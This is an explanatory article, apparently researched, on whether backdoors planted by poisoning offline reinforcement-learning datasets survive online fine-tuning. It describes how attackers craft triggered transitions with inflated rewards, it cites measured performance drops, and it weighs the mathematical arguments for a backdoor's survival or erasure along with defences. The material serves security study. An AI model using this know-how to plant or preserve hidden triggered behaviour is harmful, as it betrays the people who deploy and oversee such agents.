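# Do backdoor triggers planted in offline data survive online reinforcement learning fine-tuning?

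## How a backdoor enters through offline data, and what online fine-tuning adds

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that occurs only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the model's input. An attacker can plant one in a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns to make sequences of decisions) without access to the agent itself, by tampering with the recorded data it learns from. Many agents trained on recorded data then go through a second round of training, in which they act and learn from the results. It is not obvious whether this second round removes the backdoor.

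### States, rewards and values

A reinforcement-learning agent works in small steps of time. At each step the world around it, the environment, is in some state: for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its parts. The agent receives an observation of that state and picks an action, such as how hard to turn each joint. The environment returns a number, the reward, and moves to a new state. The record of one such step, $(s, a, r, s')$, is a transition. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$, and it usually takes the form of a neural network. Training aims at a high return, which is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards often counting for less through a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

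$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

An action that earns a high immediate reward can lead to poor results later, so many algorithms train a second network, the Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. The policy then shifts towards actions with high Q-values, so a bad action with a falsely high Q-value becomes more likely.

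In classic, online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers all its experience by trial and error. This is slow, and it is dangerous with a real car or a rescue robot. Offline reinforcement learning avoids the problem by learning a policy from a fixed dataset of recorded transitions, often collected by somebody else, without acting in the environment.

The price is a ceiling on quality. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it as an upper bound: the quality of the dataset limits the performance of the policy. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, add that purely offline policies often fail in states the dataset does not cover. The usual remedy is online fine-tuning, further training on experience that the agent gathers by acting, and the two stages together make up offline-to-online reinforcement learning.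 A looser version of the recipe, in which the first stage may simply imitate recorded examples, is now the predominant one from language models to robotics, according to Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*

### How poisoned data plants the backdoor

The standard example of a dataset backdoor comes from Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, a paper that later appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their attacker can alter a public dataset and nothing else. The attacker has no access to the environment and does not know which algorithm the victim will run. Gong and colleagues write the attacker's aim as making this sum small:

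$$\sum_{s} \mathrm{Dist}\left[\pi(s), \pi_n(s)\right] + \sum_{s} \mathrm{Dist}\left[\pi(s+\delta), \pi_w(s)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is the trigger, $\pi_n$ is a normal, competent policy, $\pi_w$ is a policy that gets as little reward as possible, and Dist measures how much two policies' actions differ. The first term favors normal behavior when the trigger is absent, and the second favors failure when it is present.

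To plant the backdoor, the attacker replaces a fraction of the transitions with fake ones. Each fake transition pairs an observation containing the trigger with an action that is bad in that state, and assigns it a high reward. The high reward matters because only lowering the rewards for good actions under the trigger would make the agent less likely to choose them, but no more likely to choose any particular bad action.

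If the victim's algorithm uses a Q-function, each training update moves $Q(s,a)$ towards roughly $r + \gamma Q(s', a')$, the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate of future value. On a poisoned transition, the inflated $r$ raises the estimated value of the bad action in the triggered state, so the policy learns to choose that action when the trigger is present. The same network learns ordinary values from the other transitions, so the agent behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

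Algorithms without a Q-function are also vulnerable. Behavioural cloning ignores rewards and copies the recorded actions, so if the data pairs the trigger with bad actions often enough, the agent will copy those too.

The triggers are small. In the robot tasks, Gong and colleagues overwrite three of the 11 or 17 numbers in an observation. In a driving task, they place a white patch over less than 1% of the camera image.

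### How strong the planted behaviour is

Gong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data in four tasks. In three of them (Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D), a simulated robot has to hop or run forward, and in the fourth, Carla-Lane, a simulated car has to keep its lane. They trained agents with nine offline algorithms on each poisoned dataset and averaged returns over 100 episodes per agent. Without the trigger, poisoning reduced performance by only 3.4% on average. They then presented the trigger either for one step at a time at regular intervals or in one continuous burst.

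| Task | Cost of poisoning, no trigger | Drop with a one-step trigger every 20 steps | Drop with one 20-step burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.3% | 23.4% | 53.9% |
| Walker2D | 3.0% | 29.9% | 64.7% |
| Carla-Lane | 0.7% | 17.2% | 47.4% |

The burst covers about 2% of a robot episode, which lasts up to 1,000 steps, and about 10% of a driving episode, which lasts around 200 steps.

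These percentages are drops in normalised return, on a scale that runs from the return of a deliberately terrible agent to that of the best clean one. On Hopper, those returns are 252 and 3,559. The behavioural-cloning agent scored 3,544 without the trigger and 699 with the burst, so its normalised return fell by 86.4% and its raw return by about 80%.

The averages also give equal weight to agents that never learned the task. In Carla-Lane, the best clean agent earned 440, and only three of the nine poisoned agents came close to that without the trigger. Those three lost 35.5%, 36.1% and 9.1% under the burst. The largest drop in the driving task, 94.0%, came from an agent that scored −16 even without the trigger. The 47.4% average therefore probably overstates the effect on an agent that has learned to drive. The robot results are more reliable, since the agents that had learned their task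 lost between 40% and 86%.

There is a more basic worry. Overwriting part of an observation could disturb any agent, poisoned or not, and then the drop would have nothing to do with a backdoor. Gong and colleagues checked this by showing the trigger to clean agents, one step in every 20. The clean agents lost 3.3% on average and the poisoned agents 27.4%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the poisoning. They ran this control with the spaced-out trigger, though, and not with the 20-step burst behind the headline figures. (The spaced-out trigger is the sparser of the two only in the sense that its appearances are scattered. In a full robot episode it occupies about 50 steps against the burst's 20.)

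The burst figures also need some caution because a re-run of BAFFLE produced much smaller drops. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used the same 10% poisoning rate and three of the nine algorithms. On Half-Cheetah, the 20-step burst reduced return by only 2% to 3%, whereas Gong and colleagues had reported 52% to 59% for the same three algorithms. The results were much closer for a one-step trigger every 10 steps, with drops of 22% to 37% in the re-run and 33% to 40% in the original. BAFFLE was the rival baseline in *CS-GBA*, and baselines are not always tuned with the most care. Still, the gap is large enough that each experiment has to measure the backdoor's strength before fine-tuning instead of assuming it.

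### One run from offline to online

A common pairing is conservative Q-learning offline and soft actor-critic online. Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024) attack this pairing with a different kind of poison in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, and their preprint, *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, gives the full training loop. With a BAFFLE-style dataset in place of theirs, the loop would go as follows.

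In the offline stage, the algorithm draws every training batch from the dataset $D$, of which 10% is counterfeit, so a batch of 256 transitions contains about 26 counterfeits. For each batch, it first updates the Q-function and then moves the policy towards actions with higher Q-values. The conservative part is a penalty that holds down the values of actions missing from the data, which the Q-function otherwise tends to overestimate because the data has no outcomes to correct it. The penalty does not prevent the poisoning. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with conservative Q-learning still lost 49.5% on average under the burst.

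Soft actor-critic then starts online fine-tuning from the offline-trained weights of both the policy and the Q-function, so any link those weights contain between the trigger and the bad action carries over.

In the online stage the agent acts. It observes a state, takes an action, receives a genuine reward, and adds the new transition to $D$, which now serves as the replay buffer, the store from which the algorithm draws its batches. The algorithm then samples a batch from this same $D$ and updates the Q-function and the policy again, this time without the conservative penalty and with a bonus for keeping the actions somewhat random. The attacker has no hand in any of this. But the early online batches still consist almost entirely of old data, counterfeits included, and the fresh share grows only as the agent keeps acting. (Other recipes fix the offline share at one half, or discard the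 old data, as Li and colleagues describe.)

A backdoor can reach the online stage through the weights and through the buffer, so blocking one route may leave the other open. Dong and colleagues study a variant that keeps the pretrained policy but starts the Q-function from random weights. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, they found that pretraining the Q-function brought little or no lasting benefit, so a developer might well skip it. Skipping it would remove the false Q-values. But their replay buffer starts out filled with the offline dataset, and if that dataset were poisoned, the new Q-function could learn the same false values again.

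### What counts as survival

To decide whether a backdoor has survived, an experimenter has to measure the response to the trigger twice, before the online stage and after it. The simplest measure is the performance drop, the relative loss of return when the trigger appears. With $J$ for the normalised return of a policy without the trigger and $J_\delta$ for the return of the same policy with it,

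$$\text{drop} = \frac{J - J_\delta}{J}$$

Raw return with the trigger present would be a misleading measure of the backdoor's strength, because fine-tuning generally raises the agent's return both with and without the trigger. For example, an agent might score 60 without the trigger and 30 with it before fine-tuning, then 90 and 45 afterward. Its triggered return has risen by half, but the trigger still cuts its return by 50%, so measured by relative drop, the backdoor is as strong as before.

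A clean agent, shown the same trigger, provides the baseline. Ideally it goes through the same two stages, since fine-tuning may also change how well an agent copes with odd observations in general. The part of the drop that belongs to the backdoor is then the poisoned agent's drop minus the clean agent's. In Gong and colleagues' control that comes to 27.4 − 3.3, or 24.1 percentage points, before any fine-tuning. If a similar gap remained after an online stage, the backdoor would have survived; a gap near zero would mean that online training had erased it, at least as far as return can reveal. (Gong and colleagues did run a before-and-after test of their own, but with further training on a fixed clean dataset and no interaction.)

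Return is still an imprecise measure of whether a backdoor survives. A robot that has become steadier may still take the planted action but recover from the stumble, so the drop in return shrinks even though the backdoor remains. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, measures the behaviour directly. It works best when that behaviour is easy to recognise, such as a specific command from a language model. For a robot whose actions are continuous torques, the experimenter must first decide how close an action has to be to the planted one to count as a success.

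General claims about recovery depend on how recovery is measured. Yu and colleagues assume that an agent will eventually recover from any offline attack if online training can go on forever. That assumption fits their own attack well, because it has no trigger. The attack inflates Q-values so that performance falls early in the online stage, and the agent encounters the damage during ordinary training. The return without a trigger is what recovers, and in a backdoored agent that return was close to normal from the start.

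If online fine-tuning corrects only the agent's behaviour in situations it experiences, the backdoor survives, because the agent hardly ever encounters the trigger. But the same network weights produce the agent's behaviour in every state, so changing them for ordinary states could also change the response to the trigger and make the backdoor fade.

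## The case for survival: training corrects only what the agent experiences

The case for survival is that an agent learns only from what it experiences during online fine-tuning, and it hardly ever encounters the trigger while doing its ordinary task, as Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) conjectured in passing in *BACKDOORL*. The argument has four premises.

1. Every online update is an average over states that the agent has experienced.
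2. Triggered states, those whose observation contains the trigger, are absent from that experience or very rare in it.
3. The updates therefore carry no information about the right response to the trigger.
4. The backdoor costs no return while the trigger is absent, so nothing in training selects against it.

The conclusion is that the agent responds to the trigger after fine-tuning just as it did before.

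That conclusion also requires a fifth premise, that training on clean states does not change the response to the trigger. Even when training carries no information about a response, it can change that response as a side effect of changes it makes for other inputs, which is called interference. The fifth premise is provable for a lookup table and partly provable for a linear model, but only plausible for a deep network.

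### Updates as averages

The first premise holds by construction. The Q-function, or critic, trains by making this loss small:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim B}\left[\left(Q_\theta(s,a) - r - \gamma\, Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $B$ for the replay buffer, $a'$ for the action the policy picks in $s'$, and $\bar\theta$ for an older copy of the weights that the algorithm holds fixed. The expectation is an average over transitions from the buffer. If a share $p$ of those transitions contains the trigger, the loss splits in two:

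$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{clean}} + p\,L_{\text{triggered}}$$

With $p = 0$ the second term vanishes, and the algorithm never compares its estimate for a triggered state with a real outcome. (A poisoned dataset left in the buffer would keep $p$ above zero, but it would reinforce the backdoor. The harder test for the survival case is a developer who has thrown the old data away, and the rest of the argument assumes one.)

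Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the standard formula for the direction of the update:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\nabla_\theta V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\left[\,\sum_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

$V^{\pi}$ is the expected return from the starting state. The term $\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a\mid s)$ is the change in weights that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and the formula scales it by how good the action is. The states come from the visitation distribution, which measures how often the current policy meets each state while acting, with later steps counting for less:

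$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s)$$

A state that the policy never visits has $d^{\pi}(s) = 0$ and adds nothing to the average. Soft actor-critic instead averages its policy update over states from the buffer, which holds only recorded states. Its bonus for random actions could in principle make the planted action less likely, but the bonus is averaged over the same states, so it has no effect in a state that never appears in a batch.

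### In a lookup table, an unvisited entry never changes

Suppose the agent stores its policy as a table, with one row for each observation and one probability for each action. The triggered observation then has a row of its own, even though the world behind it is in the same state as without the trigger. (A sticker in front of a car's camera changes what the agent observes and leaves the car where it was.) For such a table, the formula of Agarwal and colleagues reduces to

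$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi}}{\partial \pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^{\pi}(s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

If $d^{\pi}(s)$ is zero, the derivative is also zero, however bad the action is. A table of Q-values behaves the same way. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, Q-learning moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the observed result and changes no other entry, so an entry the agent never visits keeps its offline value through any number of updates. For tabular agents, this proves the survival claim, including the fifth premise.

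It also means that an agent can finish training and still be badly wrong under the trigger. A vanishing gradient is normally a sign that a policy is close to optimal, but this depends on which states training visits. In *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), Agarwal and colleagues prove that the gap between a tabular policy and the best possible one is at most the improvement that the gradient still offers, multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is how often the best policy would visit a state under the conditions of interest, divided by how often the training policy visits it, taken at the state where this is largest. According to the paper, it is finite if and only if the training distribution includes every state that the target distribution includes. Suppose triggered observations are extra states in which an episode might begin. If training never reaches them, the ratio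 is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. If a triggered state is rare instead of absent, the bound still holds but is weak. For a state that makes up 2% of the target distribution and 0.001% of training, the ratio is 2,000.

### Why a dormant backdoor costs nothing

The claim that nothing selects against the backdoor also has a short proof. Agarwal and colleagues make heavy use of an identity known as the performance difference lemma, which compares the returns of any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$:

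$$(1-\gamma)\left(V^{\pi} - V^{\pi'}\right) = \sum_{s} d^{\pi}(s) \sum_{a} \pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi'}(s,a)$$

The advantage $A^{\pi'}(s,a)$ is the expected gain in return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following $\pi'$, rather than following $\pi'$ from the start. Let $\pi$ be the backdoored policy and $\pi'$ a repaired version that acts identically in every clean state. If $\pi$ visits only clean states during fine-tuning, the average advantage of its actions is zero in each of them, so the two policies have equal returns. A developer therefore cannot tell from online reward, however much they collect, which of the two policies they have.

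*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines the ideal attacker this way. The attacker starts from an optimal policy, leaves it untouched on all states that occur in clean play, and alters it freely elsewhere, as long as the policy's behaviour doesn't change too abruptly between neighbouring states.

The premise holds exactly for an ideal backdoor but only approximately for one planted through data. In the experiments of Gong and colleagues, poisoning hardly affected normal return on Half-Cheetah but reduced it noticeably more on Hopper. Some of the Hopper loss may come from the agent taking the planted action in states without the trigger. Online training would work against this, because the agent does experience those states.

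### A linear example

A table shares nothing between one state and the next, which makes survival easy to prove and not very interesting. The simplest model that does share is a linear one. Take a single decision between a good action and a bad one, and let the agent estimate their values from a constant and one feature $z$, which is 0 in every clean state and 1 when the trigger is present:

$$Q(\text{good}) = 10 + 0\cdot z \qquad\qquad Q(\text{bad}) = 4 + 8\cdot z$$

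| | No trigger ($z=0$) | Trigger ($z=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Good action | 10 | 10 |
| Bad action | 4 | 12 |

The true values of the actions are 10 and 4 in both columns. The agent learned the 8 from the poisoned data, and that number is enough to make it prefer the bad action under the trigger.

Now fine-tune on clean experience. Write $b$ for the constant in the bad action's estimate (now 4), $w$ for the trigger weight (now 8) and $y$ for the reward the agent receives after taking the bad action. The squared error is $(b + wz - y)^2$, and its derivatives are

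$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b} = 2\,(b + wz - y) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial w} = 2\,(b + wz - y)\,z$$

On clean data $z$ is 0, so the derivative for $w$ is exactly 0 whatever the error. If the bad action earns 7, the error is −3 and the derivative for $b$ is −6, so gradient descent raises $b$. The trigger weight $w$ stays at 8 however many updates the agent makes on clean data.

This result assumes plain gradient descent, without the weight decay that many developers add to pull all weights towards zero. It also covers only the trigger weight. Which action wins under the trigger also depends on the 10 and the 4, and online training could still erase the backdoor by changing those.

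If the trigger never appears during fine-tuning, $w$ provably stays unchanged. If it appears very rarely, the backdoor's survival depends on how many times the agent encounters it during the run. In the example, an agent that encounters the trigger takes the bad action, because its estimated value is 12 and the good action's is 10, and receives the true reward of 4. If plentiful clean data keeps $b$ at 4, the error equals $w$, and with a learning rate of 0.01 each such encounter removes 2% of $w$. The agent prefers the good action again once $w$ falls below 6, which takes 15 encounters, very few for a training run of a million steps.

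### Triggers outside the clean subspace

Bharti and colleagues built a whole defence on the idea that a trigger uses directions in which clean states do not vary. They treat each state as a list of $D$ numbers, shifted so that the average is zero, and decompose the covariance of the states that occur in clean play:

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[s s^{\top}\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \lambda_i\, u_i u_i^{\top}$$

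Each $u_i$ is a direction in the space of observations, and $\lambda_i$ measures how much clean states vary along it. The $d$ directions with the most variation span what Bharti and colleagues call the safe subspace. They assume the attacker can add triggers only in the remaining directions. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) later made the same assumption. The defence removes the part of each observation that lies outside the safe subspace and passes the rest to the backdoored policy, which is not retrained.

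The linear example is the extreme case, in which the clean variation along the trigger's direction is exactly zero. If it is small but not zero, the trigger weight can move, though slowly. For a linear model with error $e$ on clean data, the derivative along a direction $u$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}[e\,(u\cdot s)]$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

$$\left|\,2\,\mathbb{E}\left[e\,(u\cdot s)\right]\right| \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}\;\sqrt{\lambda_u}$$

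The limit is the product of the typical error on clean states and how much those states vary along the trigger's direction. If either is zero, the weight does not change. If both are small but nonzero, each step is tiny, but the steps can add up over a long run.

One of the two test cases in Bharti and colleagues' paper closely matches the linear example. Their agent plays the Atari game Boxing from 32 bytes of the console's memory. One of those bytes is always 0 in clean play, and the trigger sets it to 255. The policy is a fully connected neural network, but part of the proof still applies because the gradient for a first-layer weight is the error signal multiplied by that weight's input. Every weight leading out of the unused byte therefore gets a gradient of exactly zero on clean data. In their other game, Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of tiles, and the trigger is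 a small square in a corner of the screen. Each observation has 28,224 numbers, and the variation in clean observations drops off at around dimension 20,000, which leaves the attacker about 8,000 nearly unused directions. In both games, the stripped observations brought the agent back to its normal score with the trigger still on the screen, which shows that the planted behaviour depended on directions that clean play leaves unused or nearly so.

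That result holds for those two triggers, but an attacker can pick others. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) also used Breakout, with a missing tile as the trigger, in an arrangement that the game practically never produces. The same defence then failed to raise the agent's score at all. Tiles disappear in every game of Breakout, so clean play varies along the directions this trigger uses, and the proof for linear models therefore doesn't cover it. The proof for lookup tables still does, because the agent never visits a state with that particular arrangement.

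The robot triggers of Gong and colleagues, the standard attack on offline data, overwrite readings that change constantly as the robot runs. The proof that a trigger's weight stays frozen therefore likely does not apply to them either, and the case for their survival needs other support.

Many triggers will lie partly inside the clean subspace and partly outside it. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), on backdoored agents that control mobile networks, measures the fraction of the trigger's energy that falls outside. When this fraction is 1, the subspace assumption holds, and as it approaches 0, the defence stops working. The fraction is a useful but rough guide to how much of a trigger fine-tuning cannot reach. In a linear model, the trigger's effect is the sum of the effects of its two parts, and fine-tuning can change only the effect of the part inside the subspace. The poisoned weights may make the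 smaller part produce most of the total effect.

### A good agent has little left to learn

*Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a study of image and text classifiers, gives a reason for survival that does not depend on where the trigger lies. A backdoored classifier that is already almost always right on clean inputs has a small loss on them. Further training on clean inputs therefore produces small gradients and hardly changes the weights, so the backdoor survives.

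They also give a mathematical version, which approximates the network by a linear function of its weights around their current values. Fine-tune on clean inputs $X$ with correct labels $y$, and the output on any other input $x$, triggered or not, changes by roughly

$$\phi(x)\,\phi(X)^{\top}\left[\phi(X)\,\phi(X)^{\top} + cI\right]^{-1}\left(y - f(X)\right)$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists how sensitive the output on $x$ is to each weight, and $c$ is a small constant. The product $\phi(x)\,\phi(X)^{\top}$ measures how far the triggered input and the clean inputs rely on the same weights. The last factor is the residual, the error the network still makes on clean data. The coverage argument amounts to saying that the overlap is small, while Zhu and colleagues say that the residual is. Within this approximation, either one alone would be enough to preserve the backdoor.

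They checked the role of the residual on a small image classifier with 92% accuracy and a 99% attack success rate. In each of ten separate runs, they retrained it for a single pass on 1,000 clean images, deliberately mislabelling 100 images in the first run, 200 in the second, and so on up to all 1,000. As the share of wrong labels grew, both the attack success rate and the accuracy fell almost to zero, the accuracy slightly more slowly. Large errors on clean data can evidently destroy a backdoor without any triggered examples. But the wrong labels also ruined the network's performance on its main task (Zhu and colleagues restore it afterwards with correct labels). An online agent's errors push it towards better behaviour, and the experiment doesn't show how much that kind of training damages a backdoor.

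In online reinforcement learning, the small-loss argument is weakest when the offline policy has the most left to learn, and developers usually fine-tune because that policy isn't good enough yet. Among Gong and colleagues' poisoned agents, the behavioural-cloning agent on Hopper nearly matched the best clean agent, so it had almost nothing left to learn, but several of the driving agents had never learned to drive, and fine-tuning would have to change most of their behaviour.

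A good policy doesn't guarantee a small loss either. Switching from conservative Q-learning to soft actor-critic changes the target for the Q-values, so the critic has large errors until they reach their new level, even if the robot is already running well. In the variant that Dong and colleagues study, the Q-function starts from random weights. Policy gradient methods have no loss that reaches zero. At an optimal policy the average update is zero, but individual batches are noisy, so the weights still move a little.

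The amount of data differs too. Zhu and colleagues find clean fine-tuning especially unreliable when the clean set is smaller than 10% of the original training data, but an agent that collects its own experience can gather much more than that. If the small-loss argument is right, backdoors should last longest in agents that were nearly optimal before online fine-tuning. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning agents trained on poisoned datasets of different quality.

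### Which steps carry over to deep networks

Whatever the kind of model, training averages over the states the agent experiences, and a dormant backdoor does not reduce return. Whether the trigger appears online depends on the environment. Using a deep network affects only the assumption that training without the trigger leaves the response to it unchanged, and the proofs of that assumption cover only parts of the network.

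The unused byte in Boxing is one such part. Another is a ReLU hidden unit, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If a ReLU unit in the first layer outputs zero in every clean state, clean data gives zero gradient to all the weights into and out of it. Training on clean data would therefore not change a trigger detector made of such units.

Some evidence suggests that part of a network's activity is specific to the trigger. Vyas and colleagues trained a backdoored agent to cross a grid with rivers of lava, using a cross-shaped patch of lava as the trigger. They recorded 256 units of the policy network over 1,000 episodes with the trigger in view and 1,000 with the goal in view, and found significantly different patterns. Simple classifiers trained only on clean activity flagged up to 92% of the triggered episodes, with 3% false alarms. But a pattern can be distinctive even if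 its units are also active in clean states, and a unit that is weakly active in those states still receives updates and can drift.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, prove a result that marks where the freezing stops. Their model has two linear layers, $f(x) = v^{\top} B x$, in which $B$ extracts features and $v$, the head, turns them into an output. For training inputs $X$ and targets $Y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the feature layer is

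$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,\left(X B^{\top} v - Y\right)^{\top} X$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$, so gradient updates during fine-tuning do not change $Bu$, the features in that direction. They can still change the head $v$, because every input passes through it.

Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning deep image networks also tends to change the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones. Across ten datasets, fine-tuning the whole network gave an average accuracy 2 percentage points higher on familiar inputs than training the head alone, and 7 points lower on unfamiliar ones. They attribute the lower accuracy to the head adapting to the new features of the familiar data, which makes it a poor fit for the barely changed features of everything else. Fine-tuning a backdoored agent could likewise leave the features that detect the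 trigger intact while changing the layers that turn them into an action.

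## The case for erasure: shared weights change behaviour in states never visited

The most optimistic view is that enough online fine-tuning repairs any damage. Yu and colleagues write that the victim "will eventually recover from any offline attack" under unlimited online training, but they offer no proof, and their own attack has no trigger. The claim needs another argument for backdoors, and the usual one is that interference from ordinary training gradually removes them.

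### Poison that the agent corrects by acting on it

Yu and colleagues change only rewards, on 2% of the transitions in their robot tasks. They explain the idea with a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among 11 actions. The true values of the actions form a bell curve, and the offline data covers only the middle three. Conservative Q-learning estimates those three values correctly, but its penalty makes its estimates for the other eight too low.

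Now suppose the poison raises all 11 estimates by the same amount. Their ranking stays the same, so the offline agent acts as well as before. Online, the agent keeps choosing the middle actions, and their estimates fall to the true values. The other eight actions keep their inflated estimates and now look better, so the agent switches to them. The toy problem assumes a uniform rise, which the real attack approximates by tuning the reward changes against a stand-in agent. On Walker2D, the poisoned agent's return fell from 3,800 to 2,500 during the online stage, while an unpoisoned agent's return moved between 3,200 and 4,000.

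Recovery is plausible here because overvaluing an action leads the agent to try it, and trying it corrects the value. Once the agent has tried each overvalued action often enough, the best action again has the highest estimated value.

This doesn't work for an overlay trigger, which someone adds to the observation from outside and the agent's actions cannot produce. The planted action's inflated value affects the agent's choice only when the trigger is already present, so it cannot lead the agent to a triggered state. It also doesn't affect the values of ordinary states, because no clean transition has a triggered observation as its next state. However long online training runs, the agent therefore practises only in clean states.

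### How a clean update changes the triggered response

Let $L_c$ be the loss on clean online experience, and let $L_b$, the backdoor loss, measure how far the network's response to triggered inputs is from the planted one. A low $L_b$ means a strong backdoor. Write $g_c$ and $g_b$ for the gradients of the two losses with respect to the weights $\theta$. One step of gradient descent on clean data, with step size $\eta$, changes the weights to $\theta - \eta g_c$. Expanding the backdoor loss around the old weights gives

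$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b^{\top} g_c$$

The inner product $g_b^{\top} g_c$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the results. If it is positive, the clean step lowers the backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor, and if it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the step has no effect to first order, which is the assumption behind the case for survival. In a lookup table the product is exactly zero, because clean and triggered observations use separate entries. A deep network uses many of the same weights for both, and nothing in its training forces the product to be zero.

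Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive the matching formula for Q-values. Suppose the network trains on a state and action $(s,a)$, and $(\bar s, \bar a)$ is a pair outside the batch. Its estimate changes by about

$$Q_{\theta'}(\bar s,\bar a) - Q_{\theta}(\bar s,\bar a) \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(\bar s,\bar a)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a)\;\delta(s,a)$$

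where $\delta(s,a)$ is the amount by which the training target exceeds the current estimate. As in the formula of Zhu and colleagues, the change grows with the overlap in weights and the remaining error. Tang and Berseth call such changes churn and measure them as the average change in output over a reference set that shares no inputs with the training batch. An experimenter could use triggered observations as the reference set and watch a backdoor erode, or fail to, one update at a time.

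The offline stage gives some reason to expect a negative product at first. Suppose training on the poisoned dataset has settled at a minimum of $(1-p)L_c + pL_b$, where $p$ is the poisoned share. The total gradient there is zero, so $g_b$ is $g_c$ multiplied by $-(1-p)/p$, and

$$g_b^{\top} g_c = -\,\frac{1-p}{p}\,\lVert g_c\rVert^2$$

This is never positive, and with 10% poison the factor is 9. The clean and poisoned data had been pulling the weights in opposite directions with equal strength, so removing the poisoned data weakens the backdoor. But the result is exact only for further training on the same clean data with the same loss. Online fine-tuning changes both the states and the targets, so the product can have either sign.

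A large network may also fit both kinds of data so well that both gradients nearly vanish. The next term of the expansion then matters more:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, g_c^{\top} H_b\, g_c$$

Here $H_b$ describes the curvature of the backdoor loss. At a minimum, the curvature is not negative in any direction, so to this order a small step either leaves the backdoor loss unchanged or raises it. Once online training produces new errors and the weights start to move, a well-learned backdoor can therefore weaken much more than it can strengthen. The curvature term grows with the square of the step size, so large steps should be especially damaging to the backdoor.

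Experiments on image classifiers are consistent with this. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) found that large learning rates tend to erase a network's backdoor, while small ones preserve its accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights of a backdoored image encoder on a new task cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 12.7% in one pass over the data. Ordinary fine-tuning did not always remove the backdoor from finished classifiers. Repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate worked better, and in one case cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 8.2% while the network still classified 93.7% of clean images correctly.

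Part of the backdoor may remain even after this treatment. After Sha and colleagues removed one backdoor, an attacker could restore it with two passes over poisoned data, compared with the seven needed to plant it in a clean network.

The sign of the first-order term does not reliably predict on its own whether fine-tuning will strengthen or weaken a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) measured a cosine similarity of 0.20 between the clean and backdoor gradients for an ordinary trigger in a language model. Given this positive value, clean fine-tuning should have slightly reinforced the backdoor, but it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 70%. They measured only the gradients at the model's last layer, so the inner product over all the weights may have been negative. It could also have changed sign during training,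 since the formula describes a single step and a run has thousands of steps.

### Erasing a backdoor without touching the trigger weight

In the linear example from the case for survival, clean training leaves the trigger weight at 8 but changes the constants (10 for the good action and 4 for the bad one). The agent uses these constants whether or not the trigger is present. In Tang and Berseth's formula, the gradient of the bad action's estimate is $(1, 0)$ without the trigger and $(1, 1)$ with it, so the inner product is 1. Any change that clean training makes to the bad action's ordinary value therefore changes its triggered value by the same amount.

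Suppose online learning moves the clean values to 14 for the good action and 3 for the bad one, because the agent gets better at acting after the good action and the bad action turns out slightly worse than estimated. In another run, the values move to 11 and 5.

| Clean values (good, bad) | Good action with trigger | Bad action with trigger | Choice with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4, before fine-tuning | 10 | 12 | Bad |
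| 14 and 3 | 14 | 11 | Good |
| 11 and 5 | 11 | 13 | Bad |

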